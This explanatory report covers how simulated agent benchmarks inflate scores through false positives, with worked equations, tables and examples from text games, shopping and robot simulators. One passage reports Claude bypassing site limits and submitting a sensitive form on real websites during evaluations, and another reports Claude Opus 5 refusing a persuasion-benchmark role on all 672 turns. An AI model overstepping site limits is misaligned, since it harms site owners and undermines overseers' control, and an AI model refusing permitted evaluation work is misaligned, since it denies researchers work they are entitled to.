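# False successes in simulated agent benchmarks, and how to correct the scores

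## What a simulated benchmark measures

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as finding and buying an item in an online shop, changing a customer's flight booking, or clearing a table with a robot arm. Robotics researchers call this system a policy. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeed. Developers often run the benchmark in a simulator because the real environment is slow, costly or risky. A simulator is anything that stands in for the real environment or its users during the test. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes in simulation, and most readers take it as an estimate of the share it would complete in reality.

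That estimate can be too high when the simulator accepts actions the real environment would reject. The benchmark then records false positives, which are successes that would not have happened. False positives usually raise the scores of weak agents most. They can occur at several points in a test.

### One run, from task to score

WebShop is a program that imitates an online store. One of its tasks asks for a slim-fit men's henley with short sleeves, in blue, size medium, for less than $50. The agent can only type a search or click something on the page. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the store with a language model that acts as a world model, a simulator that predicts what follows each action. A world model can be trained on data, or it can be a language model prompted to make the predictions.

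In each run, the agent reads the instruction and sends a search. The world model receives the whole history plus the new action, and generates a results page that the store might have shown, with product names and prices. The agent reads the page, clicks a product, picks a colour and size, and clicks to buy. At every step, the world model also outputs a 0 or a 1 to indicate whether the task is complete. Runs last about ten steps on average, with a cap of fifty. The simulated success rate, p, is the share of 200 tasks that end in a 1. The real success rate, θ, is the share that the same agent completes in WebShop itself. WebShop is an imitation store, but "real" here refers to the system that the simulator has to predict.

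Some tasks also need a user for the agent to talk to. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the agent works with a database while a language model plays the customer. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a user simulator works. It starts with a goal, which consists of the things the customer wants, a profile, and rules about how to communicate. On each turn, it receives the agent's latest message and the dialogue so far, then writes the customer's next line. Most user simulators do this in one pass, without separately tracking which requests are still open. ARGUS tracks them in a stack, which the model updates before it writes the line.

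The last step is the success check, which scores the finished run as 1 or 0. Robot benchmarks with a programmed simulator can query the simulator's internal state, for instance to check whether an object lies inside a region, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) explains. A video model has no such state and produces only images, so a person or another model has to judge the video. Google DeepMind's robotics team used human scorers in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), while *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used GPT-5.

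A simulator and a success check can fail separately. Suppose a generated video shows a cup landing in a bin after a grasp that would have missed in reality. A judge who marks the run as a success has read the video correctly, but the success is false. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) therefore measures how well its AI judge reads outcomes in videos separately from how well its world model predicts them. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, adds the choice of tasks as another source of error. A simulator could match the real environment on every benchmark task and still give misleading scores if people rarely need those tasks done.

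### Why simulate, and what "offline" means

Robots are tested in simulation mostly to save money and time. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) points out that each physical trial uses robot hours and needs someone to reset the scene and supervise. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) makes the same case for simulating slow digital and scientific work. One action in machine-learning engineering may be a training run that takes days, and a laboratory result may need months to validate. A world model replaces these slow steps with cheap queries that can run in parallel.

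Safety is another reason to simulate. The DeepMind team wanted to know whether robot agents respect commonsense limits, but staging the dangerous scenes could hurt someone. In the Veo simulator, an agent told to quickly grab a red block drove its gripper into a human hand. The team then reproduced the behaviour with props. Software agents can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company's model Claude should not have taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one category of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

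Simulated trials are also easier to repeat. A live website changes from week to week, and people resetting a physical trial don't put a cup back in exactly the same spot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, lists reproducible trials as something a world model offers in place of repeated deployment. Reproducibility still takes some care because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so Huang and colleagues switched that randomness off.

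A test is offline if nothing touches the real environment while it runs, even if the simulator was built with real data or is later checked with real trials. Tseng and colleagues use the word more narrowly. Their offline test feeds the video model actions recorded from a real robot, so the agent never reacts to the generated pictures. In their online test, the agent does react to them. Both tests are offline in the broader sense because neither moves a robot while the video model is running.

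### Kinds of simulator

In a hand-written simulator, such as a physics engine or a text game, programmers write the rules. In the text game TextWorld, for example, a locked door stays locked until the player has the right key. An action that breaks a rule has no effect because no code exists to carry it out. The errors come from whatever the programmers left out or simplified. According to Yang, the result in robotics is that rendered images differ from camera images and simulated objects move differently from real ones.

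A language model can write the environment's replies instead. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents this way on professional tasks such as emergency-department triage. The method doesn't force these replies to obey the environment's rules, because the model writes what seems likely to come next. Some designs add a safeguard. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the system looks up stored notes about the environment, and a language model proposes a reply and the changes the action would cause. The system then applies those changes to a copy of the current state and discards them if validation fails. But it also accepts made-up changes, even ones that break an unlisted rule, if they fit the format and violate no listed constraint. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these simulators from ones in which a language model writes the environment's code.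 That code then runs like a hand-written simulator, including any mistakes the model made.

Video models predict what a robot's cameras would see. The Veo simulator takes the current view from four cameras and a sequence of commanded robot positions, and generates the next images. The agent uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. In one known fault, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

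Simulated users differ from all of these because there is no single correct reply to predict. Two real customers with the same problem may phrase it differently, and one may forget the order number. A user simulator can also be added to another kind of simulator or to an ordinary program, as τ-bench adds a simulated customer to a database.

A simulator can serve as the simulation in one comparison and as the real environment in another. RoboTwin is a hand-written robot simulator, yet *Pelican-Sim 1.0* treats it as the real environment and tests whether a video model can predict its results. That is a reasonable experiment, and far cheaper than one with robots. But its results measure how well the video model predicts a physics engine, and don't include the further gap between the physics engine and a real robot.

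### Four outcomes and three "false positive rates"

To find out which simulated successes are real, someone has to run the same task in both places, with the same agent and starting conditions. This is a paired trial. Each one has four possible results. Here is an invented agent on 100 tasks:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| **Simulated failure** | 2 | 56 | 58 |
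| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The real success rate θ is 20% and the simulated success rate p is 42%, so inflation, p − θ, is 22 percentage points. Inflation also equals the number of false positives minus the number of misses, divided by the number of tasks, or (24 − 2)/100. The misses are the two tasks the agent completes in reality but fails in simulation. The miss rate m is their share of real successes, 2/20 or 10%.

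Papers divide the 24 false positives by three different totals:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False positives as a share of all tasks | 24/100 | 24% |
| False positive rate, f (share of real failures) | 24/80 | 30% |
| False success share (share of simulated successes) | 24/42 | 57% |

In statistics, f is called the false positive rate. Huang and colleagues instead report false positives as a share of all tasks. For one small agent in TextWorld, they count 69 in 200 tasks, or 34.5%. The agent also succeeded in both places on 6 tasks and failed in both on 124, which leaves 1 miss. So f is 69/193, or about 36%, close to the reported figure. But the false success share is 69/75, or 92%, so it would be badly wrong to read 34.5% as the share of recorded successes that were false.

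Zheng and colleagues divide the number of false successes by the number of recorded successes and call the result the false positive rate. It ranges from 48.1% to 60.6% for the user simulators they compare with their own. They count a success as false when the simulated customer broke its rules, for instance by giving away information too early. Some of those agents might have succeeded with a real customer anyway, so the rate does not measure how often agents would fail with real customers.

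The meaning of "positive" can also be reversed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) studies detectors that warn when a robot is failing, so a positive there is a failure. Its false positive rate is the share of successful runs that trigger a warning, which is closer to the miss rate m than to f.

θ and p are enough to convert between the three quantities. Dividing the share of all tasks by 1 − θ gives f, and dividing it by p gives the false success share. But a study that publishes only these two success rates doesn't give enough information to fill in the table. With θ at 20% and p at 42%, the number of false positives per 100 tasks could be anything from 22 (no misses) to 42 (every simulated success false).

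Simulators can also cause false failures, which make scores too low. In *OccuBench*, one language model playing the environment left a necessary person off a staff roster, which made the correct action impossible. *MIMESIS* (2026) records a more extreme case. Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play a person whom the agent tries to persuade, but it refused the role on all 672 turns. The test software filled in a stock sentence and gave a reward of zero each time, so every agent scored 0.00 regardless of its ability.

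### The score, the ranking and the individual task

A simulated benchmark can meet one of a developer's needs without meeting the others. Developers need accurate absolute scores to decide whether to release an agent, but only the correct ranking to choose between two versions. To find the cause of a failure, they need the agent to fail on the same tasks in simulation as in reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets similar requirements for simulated robot tests, which should preserve the ranking of agents, the prediction of success and the profile of risks.

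For the absolute score, the natural measure is the gap between the two success rates. *PiL-World* (2026) uses its absolute value, |p − θ| in the notation above. A study that covers many agents or tasks can average the absolute gaps (the mean absolute error) or the signed gaps (the bias). The bias can be much smaller, because positive and negative gaps cancel. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares a video model with RoboTwin over 24 combinations of task, difficulty and agent, and finds a mean absolute error of 7.08 points but a bias of only +0.42. With 240 runs, or ten per combination, those figures are consistent with a total of nine successes too many in some combinations and eight too few in others.

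A simulator can rank agents accurately even when its success rates are wrong. The Veo simulator ranked eight robot agents accurately while predicting success rates below the real ones, so its inflation was negative. Robotics papers often measure ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each agent's violation is the largest real gap in success rate between it and any agent that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, or 0 if there is no such agent. The MMRV is the average of these violations. Suppose three agents really succeed on 20%, 50% and 55% of tasks, and the simulator gives them 42%, 65% and 60%. Only the top two have swapped, and their real gap is 0.05. The MMRV is therefore (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the simulator more than doubled the weakest agent's success rate.

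The other common statistic, Pearson correlation, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Adding 20 points to every simulated score would not change the correlation, so Tseng and colleagues are too generous when they describe it as a measure of absolute calibration.

A good ranking result also holds only for the agents in the study. The video survey warns that a simulator tuned on familiar agents may misrank a new agent that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a fault in the simulator. Some ranking results involve no real environment. *OccuBench* reports that two language models, each simulating the environment, agreed on 24 of 28 pairwise comparisons between agents (85.7%). This is useful evidence that the ranking does not depend much on which of the two models is the simulator, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right, since both could be lenient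 in the same places.

Agreement on individual tasks is the hardest to get, and matching success rates can completely hide disagreement. GPT-5 completed 39.0% of tasks in both the real WebShop and Huang and colleagues' simulated one, so its inflation was zero. But when they ran the actions it had chosen in simulation, unchanged, in the real store, only 73% of the tasks it had originally completed there still succeeded (about 57 of 78). *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* compares six robot agents on 90 matched sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. These figures show that the simulator reproduced the agents' scores and order very closely, but they would be identical if it had shuffled each agent's successes and failures among its 90 sessions.

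Even when a simulator reproduces which tasks an agent fails, it may not reproduce why. *WorldFailBench* (2026) sorts the failures of five robot agents into planning and execution mistakes, and checks whether world models reproduce how often each occurs. The world model with the best correlation on success rates, 0.597, had correlations of 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. Another had a positive correlation for planning (0.353) and a slightly negative one for execution (−0.086). A developer using the second model to decide what to fix might get some help with planning, but would learn nothing reliable about which agents make more execution mistakes.

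## Why false positives help weak agents most

False positives help weak agents most mainly because weak agents fail more tasks, and a false positive can only happen on a task the agent really fails. An agent that fails 90 tasks in 100 has 90 chances to be wrongly credited with a success, while an agent that fails 20 has only 20.

### The equation

Take an agent with real success rate θ. Of the tasks it really completes, the simulation misses a share m and records the remaining 1 − m. The tasks it really fails make up 1 − θ of the total, and the simulation records a share f of them as successes. Adding the true and false successes gives the simulated success rate:

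p = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the inflation:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − mθ

The term f(1 − θ) counts the false positives and mθ counts the misses. As agents get better, there are fewer failures to mistake for successes and more successes to miss. Inflation therefore falls steadily, from +f for an agent that always fails to −m for one that always succeeds. It reaches zero at θ = f/(f + m), so scores are too high below this value and too low above it.

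The invented agent in the previous section had f = 30% and m = 10%. With those error rates fixed and only the agent changing, the equation gives:

| Real success rate | False positives per 100 tasks | Misses per 100 tasks | Simulated success rate | Inflation (points) | False success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30% | +30 | 100% |
| 10% | 27 | 1 | 36% | +26 | 75% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 60% | +10 | 25% |
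| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 0 | 10% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 78% | −2 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 90% | −10 | 0% |

The same simulator more than triples the score of the agent with a true success rate of 10% and slightly lowers the score of the agent with a true rate of 80%. It raises scores below a true rate of 75% and lowers them above it. At 75% the score is exactly right, but one recorded success in ten is still false.

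The equation also shows what happens to the gap between two agents, A and B, that have the same f and m:

p(A) − p(B) = (1 − f − m) × (θ(A) − θ(B))

Here the factor is 0.6, so the real 70-point gap between the 10% agent and the 80% agent shrinks to 42 points. Agents with the same error rates keep their real order, apart from sampling noise, as long as f and m add up to less than 1, however inflated their scores are. If the sum were exactly 1, every agent would get the same score, and if it were more than 1, better agents would score lower.

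The same problem arises outside simulators. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for language models that grade answers, and their example has the same two error rates and the same crossover. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the factor 1 − f − m, which statisticians call Youden's J and have long used to assess medical tests. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that when researchers misclassify a yes/no outcome in a clinical trial, the treatment looks less effective than it is, provided that they misclassify equally often in the treated and untreated groups.

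### Five agents in a text game

Huang and colleagues tested agents of very different strength in TextWorld, where a typical task is to find a key, unlock a door, and carry food from the refrigerator to the stove. Their starting simulator was Word2World, a language model with about 7 billion parameters that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on recordings of the game. (They then retrained it to reduce false positives, as a later section describes.) Each agent attempted 200 tasks of up to 50 steps each. Four of the agents below are Qwen3 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

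| Agent | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Inflation (points) | False positives / real failures | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 42.5% | +42.5 | 85/200 | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.5% | 37.5% | +34 | 69/193 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 100% | +13 | 26/26 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 100% | +3 | 6/6 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0/0 | undefined |

The inflation and the values of f are calculated from the published figures. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, this requires no task-by-task data, because a simulated rate of 100% means the simulator recorded all their real failures as successes.

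Score inflation falls from the weakest agent to the strongest, as the equation predicts. An agent that never finished a real game scored 42.5% in the simulator. But the two weakest agents swap places in the simulated ranking, and the top three tie, although Qwen3-8B fails about one real game in eight. Huang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.846 between the real and simulated results and conclude that the simulator preserves the leaderboard well. That figure appears to include three other agents they tested, since the five in the table give only about 0.78. Either way, the correlation is high mainly because the simulator separates agents that almost always fail from agents that usually succeed, a distinction that is easy to make without a benchmark.

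In the real game, Qwen3-0.6B ran out of steps in every run and Qwen3-1.7B in 96.5% of them. In simulation, those shares dropped to 57.5% and 62.5%, equal to the two agents' simulated failure rates. So these agents failed by running out of their fifty steps, and a false positive was a run that the simulator marked complete before then.

The weak agents gained most because they had far more failures that the simulator could wrongly pass. They had 200 and 193, while Qwen3-8B had 26 and Qwen3-32B had 6. Surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that the simulator passed only about 40% of the weak agents' failures, but all of those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. If f had been 42.5% for Qwen3-8B as well, its inflation would have been 5.5 points instead of 13.

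The equation still holds for every agent because it is an accounting identity, but the extra assumption that f is a property of the simulator fails. Pooling the agents gives 186 false positives in 425 real failures, or 44%. With that single f and no misses, the equation predicts 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 37.5%, and 93% for Qwen3-8B, which scored 100%. It also puts all five agents in the right order. The swap and the ties come from differences in f between agents, which pooling hides.

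Some of these counts are small. Six false positives out of six failures are consistent with a true rate as low as 54% at the 95% confidence level. For 26 out of 26 the lower limit is 87%, so the contrast between Qwen3-8B and the two weak agents is secure. The difference between the weak agents' rates, 42.5% and 36%, could easily be chance, and so could their swap, which rests on 85 simulated successes against 75. For Qwen3-4B, which falls between the weak agents and Qwen3-8B, Huang and colleagues give only timeout rates, 25.5% in the real game and 8.5% in simulation. If its timeouts were its only failures, as they were for the two smaller models, the simulator passed at least 34 of its 51 real failures, or 67%.

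As with GPT-5 in WebShop, a simulated score can be nearly correct even when some of the runs would fail in the real environment. Qwen3-32B completed 97% of the real games and 100% of the simulated ones, yet when Huang and colleagues replayed its simulated actions in the real game, only 49% of the tasks succeeded. The agent does well when it plays the real game directly because it can react when something goes differently. The claim that weak agents gain most is therefore about scores, and doesn't imply that a strong agent's simulated runs would work in the real environment.

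### Why f depends on the agent

Each f is an average over the tasks that one agent fails and the ways it fails them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) builds this into its model of automatic checkers by giving each wrong answer its own chance of being falsely accepted. Under this model, a tester has to measure false acceptances on the mistakes of the system under test, because a checker that is excellent on random errors may be poor on those.

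The best evidence on the direction comes from language models that check each other's work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 32% to 83%. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while the stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently, so their wrong solutions read like right ones.

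Something similar may have happened in TextWorld, though Huang and colleagues did not test it. A capable agent that fails has often done most of the task before meeting one obstacle, so a simulator that leaves out the obstacle turns that failure into a success. A weak agent gets no benefit if it fails before reaching the obstacle, for example by never finding the key to a door that the simulator opens too easily.

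Work on computer code seems to point the other way. According to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), weaker models more often write programs that pass a benchmark's standard tests but fail more thorough ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also finds a link between accuracy and false positives on three coding benchmarks. But part of the 2024 comparison measures the share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests, which is the false success share. That share is higher for weak agents even when f is identical. In the first table above, it is 75% for the 10% agent and 8% for the 80% agent. So a weak model's passing programs can be wrong more often even if the tests are no more likely to pass its wrong programs than a strong model's.

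If f can rise with ability, weak agents do not necessarily gain most. Leaving misses aside, inflation is f times the failure rate. With the two values of f from Zhou and colleagues, an agent that really succeeds 30% of the time would gain 22 points (0.32 × 70), while one that succeeds 70% of the time would gain 25 (0.83 × 30). For the weaker agent to gain more, its extra failures have to outweigh its lower f. They easily did in TextWorld, where Qwen3-1.7B had 32 times as many failures as Qwen3-32B and an f about a third as large. The weaker agent therefore dependably gains more when the two are far apart in ability. Developers usually care about comparing similar agents, and there either one could gain more.

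### Other simulators, and weak agents that don't gain

Video simulators for robots mostly show the same pattern. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran successive versions of robot agents in two existing world models and in a physics engine, which served as the real environment. Both world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, probably because their training data consists largely of successful demonstrations and contains few mistakes. *DreamTrue* fits a straight line to its baseline models' results, with simulated success equal to 0.919 times real success plus 0.087. The inflation equation is also a straight line, with intercept f and slope 1 − f − m, so this fit corresponds to an f of about 9% and almost no misses.

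A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues isolates the effect of the failure rate by keeping the agent the same and changing only the position of a bowl. In one task, the agent succeeded in reality from 17 of 25 ordinary starting positions (68%), and the uncorrected world model's score was 60%. From 25 unfamiliar positions, the agent never succeeded in reality, but the score was 36%. These results fit the equation, with a crossover between the two real success rates. In another task, with the bowl in unfamiliar positions, the agent also succeeded in reality 17 times in 25, but the score was 88%. That is 28 points higher than the first score, although the agent, the world model and the real success rate were the same. The samples are small, but they suggest that f and m vary by task as well as by agent.

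The equation also predicts that strong agents can score too low, and some do. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares eight robot agents in a physics engine and in a publicly available video model. The three strongest succeeded on 79%, 82% and 85% of tasks in the physics engine, but scored about 67%, 69% and 67% in the video model. The video model must have missed at least 15% of the real successes of the first two agents and 22% of those of the best, which ended up with the lowest score of the three. Huang and colleagues found smaller drops in TextWorld with a Word2World simulator built on a different language model. Qwen3-8B scored 82.5% instead of 87%, and Qwen3-32B scored 92% instead of 97%.

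A weak agent scores too low only if the simulator's miss rate, m, is far higher than its false positive rate, f. For an agent with a real success rate of 10%, m must be more than nine times f, because the agent has nine failures for every success. This happened in the simulated WebShop, where most runs hit the step limit. Qwen3-0.6B scored 4.5% there against a real 6.5%, because the simulator missed 11 of its 13 real successes and passed only 7 of its 187 failures. An agent with no real successes can't score too low, because the simulator has no successes to miss. Its score stays at the correct value of zero only if the simulator reproduces every failure. When Qwen3-0.6B failed all 200 real runs, Word2World reproduced 115 of the failures.

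One apparent exception in the published results isn't a fair test. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares agents' success with simulated customers and with real people in the United States, and concludes that simulated customers underestimate success on the hardest tasks. The agents succeeded with real people on 30.8% of those tasks. However, the study's figures imply that "hardest" means a simulated success rate of 0%. Real success rates for such a group can only be equal or higher, so the comparison would show underestimation even if the simulated customers erred at random. The result does prove that simulated customers cause misses, but showing whether low real success goes with inflated scores would require sorting the tasks or agents by their real results.

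### Comparing agents when the gaps shrink

Smaller gaps make it harder to tell which of two versions of an agent is better. Suppose the new version raises the real success rate from 40% to 50%. With f = 30% and m = 10%, the simulated rate rises from 54% to 60%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a given difference between two models. A standard calculation of this kind, with a separate set of tasks for each version, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives about 385 real tasks per version, or about 1,065 simulated ones. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap 0.6 times as large requires nearly three times as many.

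Shrinking the gap between agents is a bigger problem on small benchmarks, where only large gaps are statistically significant. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to reach significance, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). If a simulated benchmark of that size also shrank gaps to 60% of their real size, the real difference would have to be about 18 points. Running both agents on the same tasks and comparing them task by task lowers both figures.

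Gap shrinkage also matters when choosing a simulator. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for rule violations in a set of responses where only 8.3% contain one. The first judge is right 90% of the time and the second 85%, but the first finds only 57% of the violations, while the second finds 76%. The first shrinks the differences between models to 49% of their real size and the second to 61%, so the less accurate judge is better for comparing models. Similarly, a simulator can agree with reality on most tasks simply because the agents in the test nearly always fail. The simulator with the lowest f + m is the best choice for comparing agents.

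Simulated tasks cost little to run, so a developer can often make up for shrunken gaps by running more. More tasks won't help when the two agents have different error rates. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison is the difference between the two agents' own errors. If a simulator overrates both by 30 points, the measured gap between them is still exact. In TextWorld, inflation was 8.5 points higher for Qwen3-0.6B than for Qwen3-1.7B, but the real gap was only 3.5 points, so the simulator ranked the weaker agent higher. *Compression Forcing* (2026) reports that a video model also reversed a ranking, rating an early version of the robot agent RT-1 above the fully trained one.

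Developers mostly compare versions of the same system, so it would help if related agents always had similar errors. Ariq and Ahmad tested this with 45 agents on each of two movement tasks in a physics engine. On the walking task, their learned world model put 4.4% of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the running task, though, the errors cancelled slightly less within a training run than between runs. Closely related agents are probably safer to compare, but a developer would have to check this for each simulator.

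Picking the highest score from a long list adds another risk, because the winner is likely to be an agent whose errors happened to raise its score. On the walking task, choosing the agent with the best simulated result from a pool of 8 lost an average of 0.047 on a normalised scale, compared with choosing the agent that was really best. With a pool of 32, the loss rose to 0.083. On the running task, where the ranking was already almost perfect, the larger pool did no harm.

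The same problems arise when tracking progress over time, and in TextWorld they are severe. If the five agents were successive versions of one system, the first real improvement, from 0% to 3.5%, would look like a 5-point decline. The simulated score would then reach 100% with Qwen3-8B, hiding the last 13 points of real progress from the developer.

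## Language-model environments that accept impossible actions

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent types commands and reads what happens. One task is to find two tissue boxes and put them on a coffee table. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes an agent that completed this task in a simulation, where a language model was prompted to act as the environment. The same commands would have left the table empty in the real game.

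At step 17 the agent was holding the first box and typed a command to put it on the table. ALFWorld's verb for placing an object is "move", so the real game doesn't support that command and returns "Nothing happens". The simulator's output said that the box was now on the table.

The simulator's later replies were all consistent with this mistake. At step 19 the agent took the second box from a dresser, which the simulator allowed because the agent's hands were empty in the simulated game. At step 21 the agent "put" the second box on the table, and the simulator marked the task complete. On replay in the real game, all three commands did nothing. The two placements used the wrong verb. The pickup was a valid command and failed only because the first placement had never happened, which left the agent's hands full.

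On 100 ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded 93% of the time in the real game and 97% in the prompted simulator. The simulator's score was only 4 points too high, but just 3% of the tasks succeeded when the researchers replayed the agent's commands from the simulator in the real game.

At least 94 of the agent's 97 simulated successes failed on replay, but only 4 to 7 were false positives, because the agent failed only 7 tasks when it played the real game itself. In the real game it usually read "Nothing happens", tried something else and found the right verb. The simulator would also have accepted the wrong verbs from a weaker agent that never found the right one, and that agent's score would probably have been far too high.

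### Where the wrong replies come from

A language model that simulates a household game has to learn rules it can't work out from common sense, such as that the game accepts "move" and rejects "put". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built the Word2World simulators, tested how often models could predict ALFWorld's next reply exactly. Prompted models were correct on 35% to 65% of steps without examples, and on at most 77% with three examples. Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 99.87% after training on about 40,000 recorded runs.

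These differences compound over a run, and the successful ALFWorld runs collected for *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* average 21 steps. If errors were independent, a simulator that gets 77% of steps right would get a whole run of that length right about once in 250 attempts, and one that gets 99.87% right would do so 97% of the time. This estimate is rough because errors cluster and exact matching also penalises harmless changes of wording, but it fits the replay results. Only 3% of tasks succeeded on replay with the prompted simulator, whereas with Word2World the replayed success rate averaged 96% of the real one.

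A simulator also has to keep track of what has changed. A language model that only continues a transcript has no separate record of where things are. It infers the current state at every step from the transcript, including its own earlier mistakes, which is why the tissue-box run stayed so coherent after step 17. Some changes never appear in the replies. For example, deleting a file in a terminal may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail.

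A simulator that loses track of the game state can make a good run fail, as well as let a bad one succeed. Huang and colleagues describe a TextWorld game in which the agent, Qwen3-8B, had reached the kitchen with a lettuce and only had to put it on the stove. In the real game it did so and finished in 8 steps. In a Word2World simulator it walked south into the living room, and the exit back north disappeared. When it looked around the living room, the simulator described the bedroom. The agent wandered until it reached the 50-step limit.

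Training data can teach a simulator to report success too readily. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to simulate software tools, using only tool calls that had changed something. They then tested it on 100 calls that should change nothing, either because the tool rejects them or because they only look something up. The model got every reply wrong, and tended to write success messages where the real tool returned an error or a brief acknowledgement. Adding rejected and no-change calls to the training data raised the share of correct replies to 73–78%. The first version had predicted the state correctly for 96% of the same calls, even though its replies to the agent indicated otherwise.

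Missing information may have a similar effect. In ALFWorld, Li and colleagues gave their simulator a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't yet see. They had no such description for TextWorld, so the simulator had to invent the contents of closed refrigerators and unvisited rooms. Because the task instruction names the item the agent needs, the simulator could easily invent a refrigerator that contains it. This could explain some of the TextWorld false positives, but Huang and colleagues did not sort them by cause. They suggest that the simulator relaxes constraints, leaves out blocking details or writes text that sounds as if the task is complete.

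The last cause is an agent that behaves differently from the agents in the recordings used to train the simulator. Word2World learned from runs by GPT-4o. It handled new room layouts in ALFWorld well, with simulated success staying close to real success, but it handled new behaviour less well. In SciWorld, a text game of science experiments, GPT-4o-mini completed only 70% as many tasks on replay as when it played the real game directly. In TextWorld, it completed 71% as many. The stronger GPT-4.1 did no worse on replay in either game. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to weak agents reaching situations that GPT-4o never reached, where the simulator must extrapolate. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception to this pattern, because it completed every real TextWorld game but only 76% on replay.

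### What replay can and cannot detect

Li and colleagues turn replay into a measure by comparing each agent's success rate on replay with its real success rate. Their consistency ratio is

consistency ratio = replayed success rate / real success rate

A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that decisions made in the simulator also work in reality. For the prompted ALFWorld simulator it was 3/93, or 0.03. These five results show how differently the ratio and the inflation can behave:

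| Agent and environment | Real | Simulated | Replayed | Consistency ratio | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted simulator | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | +4 |
| GPT-4-turbo, SciWorld | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0.99 | +13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TextWorld | 100% | 100% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciWorld | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 0.88 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5, WebShop | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.5% | 0.91 | 0 |

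The simulated success rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the ratio can be almost perfect while the benchmark score is badly wrong. GPT-4-turbo's score in SciWorld was 13 points too high even though its ratio was 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, succeeded more often on replay than in the simulator, so on at least 12% of tasks the simulator recorded a failure for actions that would have worked.

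The ratio also compares totals, which lets gains on some tasks hide losses on others. GPT-5's 71 successful replays in WebShop included about 14 tasks that it had failed in the real store. Huang and colleagues' pairwise ratio follows individual tasks instead:

pairwise ratio = tasks that succeed both in reality and on replay / tasks that succeed in reality

For GPT-5 this gives 57/78, or 0.73, which is much more accurate than 0.91. But the pairwise ratio cannot detect false positives, because it leaves out every task that the agent failed in reality. It therefore uses the fewest tasks for the agents whose scores are most inflated. Qwen3-0.6B had 85 false positives in TextWorld and no real successes, so its pairwise ratio is 0/0. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio would be based on seven tasks.

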